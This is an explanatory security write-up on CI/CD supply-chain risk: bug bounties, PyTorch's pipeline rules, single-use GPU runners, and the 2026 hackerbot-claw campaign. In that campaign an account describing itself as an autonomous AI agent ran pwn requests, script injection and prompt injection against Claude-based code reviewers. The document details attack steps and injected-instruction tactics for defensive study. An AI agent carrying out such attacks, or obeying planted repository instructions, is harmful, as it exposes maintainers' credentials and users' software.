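Khan attributes the gaps in his evidence about GitHub's own systems to the programme's terms and his own code of ethics. He never logged in to the server whose password he had copied, but he kept a program on GitHub's machines for four days after sending the report. The researchers deleted the logs of their first jobs at both GitHub and PyTorch. This made the demonstration more realistic, because a real attacker would do the same, but it also removed a record the owners could have used to check the researchers' account of what they did.

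On March 21, 2026, a group of outside researchers reported to Meta that an unprotected web address gave out a cloud credential. Starting from that credential, they had reached GitHub tokens with read and write access to 507 private repositories. Meta closed the route within two days and paid $157,000. The researchers had established what the tokens could reach without copying any files, but they had still collected live credentials from one system after another, which would be hard to defend without the owner's consent.

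### What the programmes cover in 2026

Google's bug bounty rules explicitly cover repository settings, including GitHub Actions workflows, access rules and the configuration of GitHub apps. They also list stolen publishing credentials as a supply chain compromise. Google's *OSS VRP* page gives an example of a valid report, in which a write token leaks through an insecure action run on a pull request. Praetorian praised this scope after the TensorFlow report. Faults in GitHub's own service are out of scope, so a researcher has to work out whether the fault lies in the project or in GitHub.

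Google's rules offer no money for flaws in its lowest tier of projects, which includes the google-research organisation and code that accompanies Google employees' research. This tier covers a good deal of machine learning code. Someone who reported an exposed GPU server attached to a research repository would earn nothing, even if it were as exposed as TensorFlow's Arm machines were.

Google cut its rewards in 2026 as invalid, AI-generated reports piled up. *Google Has Shut Down Part of its Open Source Bounty Program* (Rudra, 2026) reports that the top supply chain reward for a standard-tier project fell to $3,133.70 in April. Google's earlier rules had offered up to $13,337. On October 1, Google stopped accepting reports about flaws in its open-source products themselves. *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports* (Poireault, 2026) quotes Google's explanation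 that "the vast majority" of automated submissions were invalid. The headline overstates the change, since Google still accepts supply chain reports, the category in which it placed TensorFlow's. Google expects to give an update on the programme in early 2027.

Since July 27, GitHub's public programme has paid $250 for a low-severity finding, $2,000 for a medium one, $5,000 for a high one and $10,000 for a critical one (GitHub, 2026). An invitation-only programme pays $30,000 or more for a critical finding, and a researcher can qualify for it with one critical finding. Researchers without a record on HackerOne, the site that runs the programme, can send up to four reports while they establish one. GitHub paid Khan because the runner-images repository was its own, whereas a misconfigured workflow in a customer's repository is normally that customer's responsibility.

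*Bug Bounty Programs in Open Source Projects*, by codenote, reports that Microsoft's bounty for its .NET programming platform covers GitHub Actions workflows and pays up to $40,000. DeepSpeed isn't part of .NET, so that bounty wouldn't by itself cover a report like Khan and Stawinski's. Meta paid bounties for the PyTorch report in 2023 and for the far larger find of GitHub tokens in 2026.

### Who pays when a foundation owns the project

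Khan and Stawinski attacked PyTorch after Meta had handed the project to the Linux Foundation, which Ducklin dates to late 2022. Meta nevertheless received their report in August 2023, dealt with the repair and paid for it. That was generous in one sense, since the foundation was by then responsible for the project. But the researchers were negotiating with a company that no longer owned the software, which may have contributed to the slow replies, though neither side has said so.

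Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines, has a bug bounty that covers supply chain flaws and pays $100 to $10,000, according to codenote. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation, which hosts the project, funds the bounty. In 2026, Google, Anthropic, AWS, Microsoft and OpenAI provided $12.5 million to help open-source maintainers sort through AI-generated security reports, according to a summary on daily.dev. That money should shorten the queues of reports, but it doesn't fund rewards for finding flaws.

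### What $250,000 measures

According to Praetorian's abstract for a talk by Khan and Stawinski, their campaign earned more than $250,000 from dozens of reports. The GitHub and PyTorch awards come to $25,500, about a tenth of that sum, and confidentiality agreements cover most of the others. The total shows that many organisations took the weakness seriously enough to pay, but it is weak evidence of how common the weakness was, because Khan and Stawinski looked for targets with high-paying programmes.

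Individual awards are also a poor measure of danger. Young received $10,000 for running commands on one PyTorch machine, while Khan and Stawinski received about half as much for reaching PyTorch's release storage. Their award may have been smaller because theirs was the second report of a known problem. Google, for example, usually pays only once for each root cause, but Meta hasn't explained the difference.

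Bounties for the same flaw also change over time. Until July 2026, GitHub paid from $20,000 to more than $30,000 for critical findings, according to The Hacker News' *GitHub Cuts Public Bug Bounty Payouts, Moves Top Rewards to VIP Tier* (2026). A newcomer who submitted Khan's report today would get $10,000, unless GitHub added a bonus, while an invited researcher would get at least $30,000.

The TensorFlow award was probably between $1,337 and $13,337, if the range in Google's later rules already applied in 2023. In the closest comparable case, Google paid Khan $7,500 for a workflow flaw in Flank, a tool for testing mobile apps, in the same category and tier (Khan, 2024, *An Obscure Actions Workflow Vulnerability in Google's Flank*). TensorFlow has far more users, and Google says a project's importance affects awards within the standard tier, so the TensorFlow award may well have been higher.

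Khan expects bounty hunters to report a textbook pwn request within days of its appearance. The flaw in Flank was less obvious. It had been in a public file since December 2020, and nobody had claimed the bounty for more than three years.

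## How PyTorch rebuilt its pipelines, and how single-use GPU runners work

After the 2023 attack, PyTorch's developers added security rules for testing and releases to the project's SECURITY.md. PyTorch's *Document CI/CD security philosophy*, the change that introduced them, gives a reason for almost every rule. Most of the rules would have blocked a step that Khan and Stawinski took. PyTorch's *Security Policy* for version 2.6.0 kept the same wording. The developers require single-use machines for releases but accept reused ones for ordinary tests, mainly to get more work out of scarce hardware.

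### Who can run code and who can merge it

PyTorch requires approval before workflows run on a pull request from anyone who isn't a member. Stawinski had recommended this rule, but PyTorch didn't adopt it at first. It would have held up the researchers' second pull request, sent after their typo fix. The *GitHub Actions Security Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security guidance, recommends the same setting and uses a typo fix as its example of the danger. PyTorch instead says it requires approval because its GPUs attract people who want free computing time.

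PyTorch readily gives regular contributors write access to keep the number of approvals down. They then don't need approval, and they can create branches in the main repository and read any secrets stored there. An attacker now has to do more useful work than correcting a typo to get write access, but gains more from it. Several of the other rules limit what a person with write access can do.

Only administrators and a merge bot can merge changes into the main and release branches. The bot checks each change against a file that lists who may approve changes to which parts of the code. After a listed reviewer approves the change, a comment on the pull request starts the merge. In 2023, Khan and Stawinski held the tokens of two other bots and believed that one could approve the other's change. The file prevents this as long as it lists no bot as an approver for any important part of the code.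 To protect the merge bot's credentials, PyTorch runs merges only on ephemeral runners and in a dedicated deployment environment.

PyTorch also publishes no compiled files on GitHub's release pages, because anyone with write access can overwrite them. This leaves an attacker no genuine download to replace there, but the attacker could still add a false one, as the researchers could have done in 2023. A false download could fool people who don't know that PyTorch never distributes compiled files that way.

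### How PyTorch protects its releases

Every PyTorch job that builds or uploads a release must run on a temporary cloud machine used only for that build. The developers were guarding against an intruder who takes over a reused runner and waits there for a release build.

Release builds must also compile everything from scratch. To save time, PyTorch's ordinary tests use a tool called sccache, which checks a shared store for a result that an earlier job compiled from the same source. But if an attacker replaces a stored result, an attack known as cache poisoning, later builds will include the attacker's version even though the source code hasn't changed. Release builds therefore ignore the store, which makes them much slower. PyTorch still uses it for tests, and tells developers not to publish the files those tests produce or run them anywhere with access to sensitive information.

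PyTorch's rule is stricter than vLLM's, which lets builds of the main branch write to the shared store. PyTorch's rule would protect a release even if an intruder had gained access to a machine that builds the main branch.

PyTorch applies a similar idea to the container images that it preloads with the software its tests need. Its image store doesn't let anyone reuse the name of a published image, so a malicious pull request can't replace an image that other jobs already use.

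Upload jobs run in deployment environments that accept only protected branches. The same restriction would have prevented Khan and Stawinski from getting the "weekly" workflow's tokens.

PyTorch goes further with its most valuable credentials, including the keys for uploading to PyPI, Conda and its own index of stable versions. It never stores them with GitHub, and a person has to publish each release by hand. An intruder who controls the whole repository can't steal these keys, whereas in 2023 the researchers obtained AWS keys that could write to the release storage. The safety of a release now depends on whoever holds the keys and on their computer. The rule covers only stable releases. PyTorch presumably still needs automatic uploads for its nightly versions, whose users were the victims of the torchtriton attack.

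Many Python projects now use trusted publishing, in which a workflow proves its identity to PyPI and receives an upload token that soon expires. Scientific Python, a community of scientific library developers, recommends it because it leaves no long-lived token to steal. PyPI's *Security Model* advises projects to build the package in a separate job, so that as few steps as possible can reach the identity token. Trusted publishing is more convenient than PyTorch's manual step and removes the risk of a lost key. But an attacker who can run code inside the approved workflow can publish immediately, whereas PyTorch's manual step gives a person a chance to notice that something is wrong.

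### Why PyTorch still reuses test machines

PyTorch runs ordinary tests on some non-ephemeral runners to have more machines available and use them more efficiently. Its developers acknowledge that an intruder may stay on such a machine between jobs from unrelated pull requests, so they keep anything valuable away from these machines. For this reason, PyTorch "does not rely on the repository secrets mechanism".

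This approach is sensible because removing secrets takes less work than cleaning a machine after every test. But PyTorch's principles don't limit what a job's GITHUB_TOKEN can do, and Khan and Stawinski started with a GITHUB_TOKEN that had write access, not a stored secret. If any job on the reused machines still receives such a token, an intruder can take the same first step, although the rules for releases would make the later steps much harder.

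An intruder on a test machine can also alter test results, which reviewers rely on when deciding whether to merge a change. Removing secrets does not prevent this.

### The life of a single-use runner

GitHub added ephemeral runners in September 2021, along with a notification that tells a project's own software when a job is waiting. The project needs a controller, a program that starts and stops its machines. GitHub's *Requirements for self-hosted runner machines* and GitHub's *REST API endpoints for self-hosted runners* explain most of the process:

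1. A contributor's GPU test joins the queue, and GitHub notifies the controller. If no suitable runner appears within 24 hours, the job fails.
2. The controller asks GitHub for permission to add a runner. It can request a registration token, which expires after an hour, or a just-in-time configuration for one runner with a name, labels and group that the controller chooses.
3. The controller starts a clean machine and passes it the token or configuration. The runner program on the machine then connects to GitHub.
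4. GitHub assigns the job to the runner. If the runner doesn't pick it up within 60 seconds, GitHub puts the job back in the queue.
5. When the job ends, GitHub removes the runner from its list. The controller destroys the machine or wipes it.

A just-in-time configuration is safer than a registration token because it works for only one runner. If a registration token leaks, someone might use it within the hour to register their own machine, and GitHub could then send other people's jobs to it.

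The controller also decides which runner group the new machine joins, and a contributor can't change this by editing the workflow file. A project could keep one group for outsiders' tests and another that only its release workflow can use. Schelkopf, who announced this workflow restriction for GitHub, presented it as a way to protect runners that can reach production secrets, particularly at organisations that hadn't yet adopted OpenID Connect.

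Destroying the machine also destroys the runner's log files, so GitHub recommends copying them to another system to help the owner diagnose faults. The copies would be just as useful after an attack, because the intruder's traces would otherwise be lost with the machine.

Besides being safer, single-use runners suit projects that add and remove machines as demand changes. Such a project may shut down a reused runner just as a job arrives. GitHub says it can't always prevent this with reused runners, but it can with single-use ones because each receives only one job.

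### Keeping registration rights off the runner

A program that registers runners usually needs a credential that can do much more. google-github-actions' *GitHub Runner Token Proxy* (2021) explains the choices. To add a runner to a single repository, the program needs administrative rights, which would also let it change the repository's settings or collaborators. To add one to an organisation, it can use either a personal access token with full control of all its owner's organisations or a GitHub App that can only manage runners. The app is the safest of these options but doesn't work for a single repository.

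If a project copied one of these credentials onto each new machine so it could register itself, the first hostile test could steal the credential. The developers of IREE, the machine learning compiler, avoided this with the proxy. Their *GitHub Self-Hosted Runner Configuration* describes the virtual machines they ran on Google Cloud when their runners belonged to the openxla organisation on GitHub.

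The proxy was a small web service that held a GitHub App's credential. When each virtual machine started, it sent the proxy a request to register as a runner. The proxy got a registration token from GitHub and sent the machine only that token. After one job, the runner program stopped and the virtual machine shut down. The proxy has no login system, so the cloud platform has to check who is calling it. The proxy refuses every request until its owner lists the organisations or repositories it may serve.

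This protects the powerful credential, but a hostile job may still be able to call the proxy from the machine it runs on and obtain a token. That token could be used to register another runner, but not to change the organisation's settings or members. A controller can avoid this problem by requesting a just-in-time configuration before it starts the machine, so that the machine never needs to request a token.

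IREE used another proxy to let each machine delete itself, and nothing else, after its job. The developers did this because Google's system for adjusting the number of machines gave each one only 90 seconds to stop, which was too short to finish a long build.

IREE's developers also used separate machines for testing pull requests and for running jobs on merged code. The two kinds of machine used different Google Cloud accounts and kept their build files in different storage areas. A job that didn't name a runner group could run on either kind, and the developers relied on careful review to prevent that mistake. As a further check, a script on the machines for merged code blocked any job started by a pull request. Each machine loaded this script from a fixed version of the repository at startup, so an outsider couldn't turn it off by editing the workflow.

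### Virtual machines, containers and physical servers

IREE's runners were cloud virtual machines. Each job got its own operating system and disk, and the cloud provider's software separated it from other customers on the same hardware. This setup is the closest match to a GitHub-hosted runner, and it also fits PyTorch's rule for releases.

GitHub recommends Actions Runner Controller (ARC) for teams that use Kubernetes. GitHub's *About Actions Runner Controller* explains that a program called the listener keeps a connection to GitHub open and waits for jobs. When one arrives, ARC obtains a just-in-time configuration and creates a pod, one or more containers that Kubernetes manages as a unit. The runner in the pod registers with GitHub, runs the job and reports the result. ARC then deletes the runner. Teams that want to manage virtual machines or their own servers without Kubernetes can use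 GitHub's Runner Scale Set Client, which communicates with GitHub but leaves them to start and clean the machines.

Deleting a pod doesn't delete the computer it runs on, which Kubernetes calls a node. dillon-cullinan (2025) announced an ARC cluster for the public runners of Dynamo, NVIDIA's software for serving large models. A GPU job there waited about two minutes if the cluster had to start a new node. After a job, the node stayed on for about ten minutes so that another job could start immediately. Two strangers' tests could therefore run on the same computer within minutes of each other, although each had a new runner. Because "ephemeral runner" can mean a new machine or only a new container, it helps to check which one a project uses.

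The owner of a physical server can reinstall its operating system after every job. CentOS, a Linux distribution, does this for the physical machines that its developers borrow for tests, including tests that damage the system, and discards the virtual machines it lends.

| Method | What the owner replaces | What the next job may share | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud virtual machine | The operating system and disk | The cloud company's hardware | Getting another suitable machine |
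| ARC on Kubernetes | The containers | The node's operating system kernel, drivers and stored images | Keeping containers separate |
| Reinstalled physical server | The operating system and disk | The hardware and its firmware | The time a reinstall takes |

### What GPUs add

A GPU needs a driver, which runs in the kernel, the most privileged part of the operating system. Each virtual machine can have its own driver, as long as the saved image matches the card. On Kubernetes, every container on a node uses the node's driver, so the owner has to keep that driver compatible with all the tests. AWS manages drivers for customers of EKS Auto Mode, the more automated form of its Kubernetes service. Customers who run the node-management software Karpenter themselves must also manage the drivers.

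The job also needs access to the GPU. Red Hat had to configure GPU passthrough before the containers on its H200 machine could run PyTorch's CUDA tests. The owner can assign a whole GPU to a virtual machine, where the virtual machine's own driver controls it. A container instead uses the driver in the host's kernel. This exposes more privileged code to attack, and a flaw in the driver could let a malicious test break out of its container.

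Container images for GPU software are large. According to AWS's *re:Invent 2025*, images for PyTorch, vLLM and similar programs traditionally take several minutes to copy to a node. AWS has shortened the copying time by unpacking an image while it downloads.

A project can easily destroy a machine after use only if it can get a replacement. IREE had one A100 machine in each of several groups, and Google Cloud often had no more available in a given zone. With only one machine in a group, the developers couldn't try a new configuration on part of it. Their autoscaler also measured CPU use, which indicates little about GPU use, so they kept a fixed number of GPU machines running. PyTorch has even fewer NVIDIA B200s. Its *Migrating a workflow from EC2 to OSDC* refers to "the single B200 we own on EKS".

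When a scarce GPU machine is cleaned between jobs instead of replaced, the card's memory may still hold data from the previous job until something overwrites it or the machine loses power. For a public project this is often a small risk, since its tests mostly use public code and models. Altered firmware would be more serious. Firmware is the software stored on the card, the motherboard and other components, so the owner of a donated server can't rule out tampering by wiping the disk and reinstalling the operating system. To alter firmware, an attacker would normally need administrator rights and a way around the manufacturer's protections, which is much harder than leaving a program running.

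### What a fresh start costs

Single-use machines spend a larger share of their time on preparation when jobs are short. If a test takes *t* minutes and the machine needs *p* minutes of preparation for each test, it spends *t* / (*t* + *p*) of its time on tests. The table shows this fraction for one GPU machine that always has another job waiting.

| Preparation before each job | Time spent on 30-minute tests | 30-minute tests per day | Time spent on 5-minute tests | 5-minute tests per day |
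|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, because the machine is reused | 100% | 48 | 100% | 288 |
| 2 minutes | 94% | 45 | 71% | 205 |
| 6 minutes | 83% | 40 | 45% | 130 |
| 20 minutes | 60% | 28 | 20% | 57 |

The two-minute figure is the wait for a new node on Dynamo's cluster. The other times are assumptions. Six minutes allows for a slow image download, and 20 minutes for reinstalling a physical server.

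On an H100 that costs $2.96 an hour, six minutes of preparation raises the cost of a 30-minute test from $1.48 to $1.78. The cost of a five-minute test more than doubles, from 25 cents to 54 cents. A project with only one B200 also loses capacity, because it can run at most 40 half-hour tests a day instead of 48.

Splitting a test suite makes the problem worse because each part needs its own preparation. A suite that takes 100 minutes on one machine needs 106 minutes with six minutes of preparation. If the developers split it into five equal parts, as Red Hat did with PyTorch's suite, they get the result after 26 minutes but use 130 minutes of machine time.

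PyTorch's argument for reusing runners is therefore strong for short tests and scarce machines, but weaker for half-hour tests on hardware it can rent. Reuse also saves money only if the next job arrives soon. On a cluster with Dynamo's settings, an isolated 30-minute test would occupy a node for 42 minutes, including two minutes to start and ten waiting for another job. Shutting the node down immediately after the test would reduce that to 32 minutes.

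A project can reduce the delay without reusing machines by starting a few clean ones before they're needed. Each machine still runs only one job, but the project pays while the machines sit idle. The project can also move short jobs off the GPU machines. CoreWeave, a GPU cloud company, shows customers how to set up separate groups of ARC runners for CPU and GPU jobs, so a formatting check doesn't have to occupy a GPU.

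### What an attacker can still do

A single-use runner protects later jobs from earlier ones, but it doesn't protect a job from the code it runs itself. If a release build downloads a compromised package, that package can copy any credential the job holds and send it away before the machine is destroyed. GitHub similarly warns that one compromised prepackaged action can expose a repository's secrets. Scientific Python advises building nothing in the job that publishes the release, so that less code has access to the credential.

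With ARC, the attacker may also try to escape the container. GitHub's example runner image lets any job become administrator inside the container without a password, which does limited harm as long as the container isolates the job from the node. That isolation is weaker if the project needs to build containers inside the runner, because the usual method, Docker-in-Docker, requires a container with extensive privileges on the node. In ARC's Kubernetes mode, the runner has some permissions on the cluster, which a hostile job could use. In other modes, ARC by default gives the runner an account without these permissions.

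A clean machine has the same network access as the one it replaces, so a single-use runner still needs a separate network, which DeepSpeed's runner lacked. The owner can also block connections to the cloud provider's metadata service. The runner program needs only outgoing encrypted web connections to addresses that GitHub lists, plus connections to any sites the tests download from. But even a strict list of allowed addresses has to include GitHub, which Khan used to control the runner-images machines.

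On PyTorch's newer machines, a standard set-up step gives jobs access to an AWS role, a set of permissions in Amazon's cloud. A hostile test may be able to change anything those permissions allow before its runner is shut down.

Services that single-use runners share, such as PyTorch's compiler cache, can also carry an attack from one job to the next. PyTorch's runners also send container image builds to a pool of machines that stay on between jobs. The pool had 32 builders for Intel and AMD processors and 8 for Arm when huydhn (2026) proposed resizing it automatically in *BuildKit autoscaling (staging + prod)*. As many as 105 Intel and AMD builds had run at once in the previous two weeks.

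The proposal limited each builder to one build at a time to spread the load, but each builder would still serve many pull requests in turn. Deleting the runner doesn't clean the builder, so an owner has to check separately whether one build can leave anything behind for the next. huydhn closed the proposal on June 10 in favour of a later version.

### PyTorch's move to more clouds

PyTorch moved its testing system to the Linux Foundation in September 2024, according to PyTorch Foundation's *Working Groups*. The foundation still describes the next stage, spreading the machines across several cloud companies, as under development. The aim, according to the foundation's *PyTorch Multi-Cloud CI Working Group*, is to let any interested organisation contribute machines without today's technical obstacles.

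Running PyTorch's tests on other clouds is hard because its existing software for starting machines works with AWS, and several test jobs rely on AWS's services and credentials. The working group is trying to make the jobs portable, collect logs from every cloud in one place, and start machines wherever there is capacity. Its prototype uses Kubernetes and ARC so that the same configuration can work at different companies.

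PyTorch has used ARC before, on Amazon's Kubernetes service. The instructions for that version are in a folder named "arc-backup-2024", which suggests that the developers set it aside. They are now moving tests to a newer ARC system. Jobs run directly on a virtual machine in the old system and in a container in the new one. The name of the container's image includes a code calculated from the files that define it, so each job gets the exact version its developers intended.

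PyTorch's developers prefer to move existing tests to the new machines gradually. A script, *runner_determinator.py*, assigns jobs to the old or new machines using settings it reads from the first comment on a GitHub issue. The settings are quick to change, but anyone who can edit the comment can influence where PyTorch's tests run.

The new production cluster was already in use in June 2026, running on Amazon's Kubernetes service. The machine types in huydhn's proposal were also all Amazon's. The cluster changed how PyTorch managed its machines but didn't yet make PyTorch less dependent on one cloud company. ARC gives each test a new runner, which is an improvement on the reused machines that the principles accept. That may not be enough for releases, because a container on a node that has served other jobs wouldn't satisfy PyTorch's rule that each release build must have its own machine.

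PyTorch's *Introducing Cross-Repository CI Relay* describes a service for hardware makers that would rather test PyTorch in their own repositories, on machines they control. When someone opens a pull request, the relay notifies every partner repository on an approved list. Each partner builds and tests the proposed code, and can send the result to PyTorch's dashboard. The result is sent with a short-lived identity token from GitHub that proves which repository it came from, so the partner doesn't need to store a PyTorch credential.

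The relay rejects duplicate results and results for changes it never announced. It also stores what a partner reports separately from what the relay has verified. A partner can still report a success that didn't happen. For now this would only mislead people who read the dashboard, but PyTorch plans to let some critical partners' tests block a merge.

These checks protect PyTorch from its partners, but the partners also need protection from strangers' pull requests. PyTorch describes no approval step before the relay sends its notification. The notification starts the partner's workflow through repository_dispatch, which lacks the limits GitHub places on fork pull requests, so the workflow can use the partner's secrets. PyTorch's sample workflow gives the job's GITHUB_TOKEN no write access to the repository. But it runs the tests in the same job that requests the identity token, so hostile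 code could request one too and report that it passed. If the partner has a cloud account that accepts such tokens from its repository, the code might also get cloud credentials. A partner can avoid this by reporting results from a separate job, but it still has to decide whose code to run on its GPUs.

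## hackerbot-claw and Trivy: workflows that hand secrets to outsiders' code

Between February 21 and March 2, 2026, a GitHub account called hackerbot-claw searched public repositories for unsafe workflows and attacked seven of the repositories. Its profile described it as an autonomous AI agent. It looked for workflows that would run an outsider's code, or act on an outsider's text, with access to the project's credentials. None of the attacks depended on a self-hosted runner.

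One of the seven repositories belonged to Trivy, a program that many projects use to scan software for known flaws. The access attackers gained through the same unsafe workflow in that repository led, within a month, to malicious versions of LiteLLM, a Python library for calling more than 100 language models through one interface.

### The seven targets

In *hackerbot-claw*, Sharma (2026) examined each attack using the public pull requests and logs. Sharma works for StepSecurity, which sells a tool that blocks the kind of network connection the attacks relied on.

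| Repository | What the attacker tried | Result |
|---|---|---|
| awesome-go, a list of Go libraries | Altering a program that checks pull requests | Code ran, and the attacker stole a GITHUB_TOKEN with write access |
| Akri, a Kubernetes project | Altering a script that updates version numbers | Code ran |
| Microsoft's ai-discovery-agent | Putting a command in a branch name | Code probably ran |
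| Datadog's datadog-iac-scanner | Putting a command in a file name | Code ran, and the attacker pushed a harmless branch |
| ambient-code's platform | Misleading an AI code reviewer | The reviewer refused |
| Trivy | Altering a set-up routine | Code ran, and the attacker took over the repository with a stolen personal access token |
| RustPython, a Python interpreter written in Rust | Putting a command in a branch name | Part of the command ran, then failed |

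Sharma gives three totals for the repositories where the attacker's code ran: at least four in the post's opening, at least six in the overview and five in the closing summary. The closing summary is the best guide because it covers each of the seven targets. The total is five or six depending on whether RustPython counts. The shell there started to run the attacker's command, but a decoding error stopped it before it could download anything, so Sharma calls the attack a partial success.

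The evidence for the other five varies. Logs confirm that code ran at awesome-go, Akri and Trivy. Datadog engineers Hamsen, Serrania and Tafani-Dereeper confirm it for their own repository in *When an AI agent came knocking*. At Microsoft, the main sign is a step that took 2 minutes and 38 seconds instead of milliseconds. Cohen (2026), in *Hackerbot-Claw*, a report for the security company Pillar, treats the Microsoft case as unconfirmed. Cohen also leaves out RustPython and counts confirmed code execution in three of six repositories.

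### How a pwn request works

A pull_request_target job can safely do its usual tasks, such as labelling and commenting, if it uses only information about the pull request, like which folders changed. It becomes dangerous when it fetches the outsider's files and runs any of them.

The awesome-go maintainers had a workflow of this kind, which checked the quality of each pull request. The theft went as follows:

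1. The attacker forked the repository and added a function to the checking program, which was itself stored there. The function was of a kind that Go runs automatically before the main program.
2. The attacker opened a pull request. GitHub started the workflow immediately, because the approval gate doesn't cover pull_request_target.
3. GitHub gave the job a token that could change files and merge pull requests.
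4. The checkout step fetched the attacker's version of the repository.
5. The next step compiled and ran the checking program. The added function sent the token to the attacker's server.

The token belonged to the job that ran the hostile code, so the attacker didn't need to change the workflow file, and a fresh GitHub-hosted machine would have made no difference. The same program would have received a read-only token under pull_request. If the job had fetched only the default branch, it would have run the maintainers' checker.

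A safe version of this workflow runs the checker from the default branch and reads the outsider's proposed list entries as plain text. If a project has to build or test the outsider's code, it can do that under pull_request and post the result from a second workflow.

The theft took six pull requests over 18 hours. Sharma says the first four failed because of errors in fetching code, while Cohen thinks they were quick probes to see which workflows would respond. The fifth ran the attacker's code, and the sixth, 11 minutes later, sent out the token. It is unknown whether anyone used the token before it expired.

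Trivy's workflow had the same flaw, but it was harder to spot. One step set up the Go programming language with an action stored in Trivy's own repository. The job had already checked out the fork, so GitHub loaded the fork's copy of the action, which the attacker had altered. No step obviously executed code from the pull request, and the comment in the file that the job never did so was wrong. To check a workflow like this, a maintainer has to trace where every file it uses comes from, including files that only prepare the machine.

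At Akri, anyone could start a workflow by commenting on a pull request to ask for a new version number. The workflow then fetched that pull request's code and ran a script from it. The attacker added one line to the script and posted the comment. The workflow later failed when it tried to push its changes, but the script had already run.

Datadog's workflow also let anyone start it by posting a comment. Its developers now accept that comment only from members or owners of the organisation. Accepting it from contributors too would have been much weaker, because a typo fix is enough to become one. The check reduces the risk but does not make the rest of the workflow safe, because a member who posts the comment on a hostile pull request still starts the job on hostile input.

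### Commands hidden in names

A workflow can be open to attack even if it never runs a file from the fork. Developers often put placeholders in a workflow's commands, for instance for the name of the pull request's branch. GitHub replaces the placeholder with the real name and then passes the command to the shell, the program that interprets typed commands. The shell doesn't separate the name from the maintainer's text, so it carries out any shell instructions the name contains. This attack, called script injection, works with any text that an outsider controls, including a pull request's title or a comment.

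RustPython used such a placeholder in a workflow that corrected the formatting of pull requests and pushed the result back. The workflow ran on pull_request_target and had access to a personal access token. The attacker opened two pull requests from a branch whose name contained a command. The first contained nothing for the formatter to correct, so GitHub skipped the vulnerable step. The second added one blank line, which led the formatter to make a correction, and the shell then tried to run the command. The branch-name attack failed, but an ordinary pwn request might have succeeded because the same workflow also ran a Python script from the fork.

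Datadog's workflow listed the documentation files that a pull request had changed and pasted the list into a command. The attacker hid another command in a file name. The hidden command ran 17 seconds after the first pull request opened, but failed. A second pull request 18 minutes later succeeded, and two minutes later the attacker pushed a new branch containing a harmless commit.

To prevent script injection, developers can store the outsider's text in an environment variable, a named value that a program can read. The shell then treats the text as data:

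```yaml
env:
  BRANCH: ${{ github.event.pull_request.head.ref }}
run: echo "Checking branch $BRANCH"
```

GitHub still fills in the placeholder on the second line, but no longer inside a command. The command contains only the variable's name, and the shell doesn't search the variable's value for further commands. Without the quotation marks, the shell may split the value into several parts or expand special characters in it. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) recommends the same method for any workflow input that could end up in a command.

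Datadog's engineers merged their fix about 11 hours after the first pull request. They moved the text into variables, added a check on who had commented, gave eight workflow files read-only permissions, and protected a related script against file names that point outside the intended folder.

The attack did little harm because of rules Datadog had already set for its whole organisation. The hijacked job's token could write to the repository, but nobody could push directly to the main branch or alter release tags, and GitHub Actions couldn't create or approve pull requests. The job also had no important secrets. Hamsen and colleagues add that an AI system Datadog uses to review incoming changes raised an alert within seconds of each pull request. The first command had run by then or soon afterwards, so the alert sped up the response but couldn't prevent the attack.

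### Files and caches that carry code between jobs

A project can avoid pull_request_target by testing the outsider's code in a pull_request workflow and posting the results from a workflow_run workflow, which has the project's credentials. The first workflow passes the results to the second as an artifact, a file that GitHub stores for later use. The design is sound, but the outsider's code runs in the first workflow and can write anything into the artifact.

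The privileged job can handle the artifact unsafely in several ways. It may run a program or script from the artifact, which amounts to a delayed pwn request. It may paste text from the artifact into a command, which permits script injection. If it unpacks the artifact into the folder that holds the project's own scripts, an outsider's file may replace one that the job runs next. It may also use the pull request number from the artifact without checking it, and so post its result, or an approval, on somebody else's pull request.

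Microsoft's ai-discovery-agent passed information between workflows in a similar way. When someone commented to request formatting, one workflow saved the pull request's branch name in a file, and a second workflow used that name to apply the formatting. Sharma places the injection in the step that wrote the file, while Cohen places it in a later shell command that used the name. The second workflow failed because the file contained the output of the attacker's command in place of the branch name. The file's contents were not safe to trust just because a separate job had created it.

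A carefully written privileged job unpacks the artifact into an empty folder, executes nothing from it and accepts only values in the expected form, such as only digits where it needs a number. It can also identify the pull request from GitHub's record of the event. Hamsen and colleagues prefer to avoid both pull_request_target and workflow_run entirely. That rule is easier to enforce across thousands of repositories than a list of safe uses, but a project that follows it has to find another way to comment on outsiders' pull requests.

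A build cache can also carry malicious files, though people often don't think of it as input. GitHub Actions has its own cache for downloaded packages and compiled files. When a pull_request job saves files there, only later runs for the same pull request can use them. In early 2026, a pull_request_target job could save files where jobs on the default branch would find them, even if its GITHUB_TOKEN was read-only. An attacker who ran code in a harmless-looking job could leave an altered package in the cache, and the release job, which had access to the publishing credentials, would load it. In December 2024, attackers used script injection and cache poisoning to put a cryptocurrency miner into releases of Ultralytics, a popular computer vision library.

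A pwn request can therefore do harm even in a job without secrets if that job shares a cache with releases. The simplest protection is to build releases without the cache, as PyTorch does.

### The AI reviewer at ambient-code

The attacker tried a different method, prompt injection, on ambient-code's platform repository. Prompt injection means putting instructions into text that an AI system will read. Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code automatically reviewed the repository's pull requests, and it reads a project's standing instructions from a file called CLAUDE.md. The attacker opened a pull request that replaced that file with instructions to add a message to the project's front page, push the change and post a false approval.

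The workflow was badly exposed because it ran on `pull_request_target`, fetched the fork's code, had permission to change the repository and let any GitHub user start a review. Claude therefore began its review with the attacker's version of CLAUDE.md as the project's official guidance. Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified the instructions in the file as an attack and posted a warning. Twelve minutes later, the attacker opened a second pull request that presented similar instructions as a consistency policy. Claude identified that attack too, and the review took 89 seconds and cost $0.39.

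Sharma calls Claude's detection the only defence that held in the campaign, which overlooks Datadog's rules for branches and tags and a restriction in ambient-code's workflow. Claude could only read pull requests, list issues and post comments, so it couldn't have changed the front page. But it could have posted the false approval, which might have misled a maintainer into merging the rest.

A few hours after attacking Datadog's scanner, the attacker opened two issues in the company's datadog-agent repository, where a Claude-based workflow assigned new issues to teams. In one, the attacker asked the model to label every open issue, and in the other, to alter the file that lists who must review which code. Both attempts failed. The text included a command to ignore the workflow's specific defensive instructions, which the attacker had evidently read.

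Four refusals are encouraging but are weak evidence that a model would resist a patient attacker. Hamsen and colleagues cite test results from Anthropic in which an attacker with 100 attempts had a 21.7% chance of at least one success against Opus 4.6 and a 40.7% chance against the older Sonnet 4.5. If the attempts were independent, the Sonnet 4.5 figure would imply a success rate of about 0.5% per attempt. At that rate, a model would still resist all four attempts about 98% of the time.

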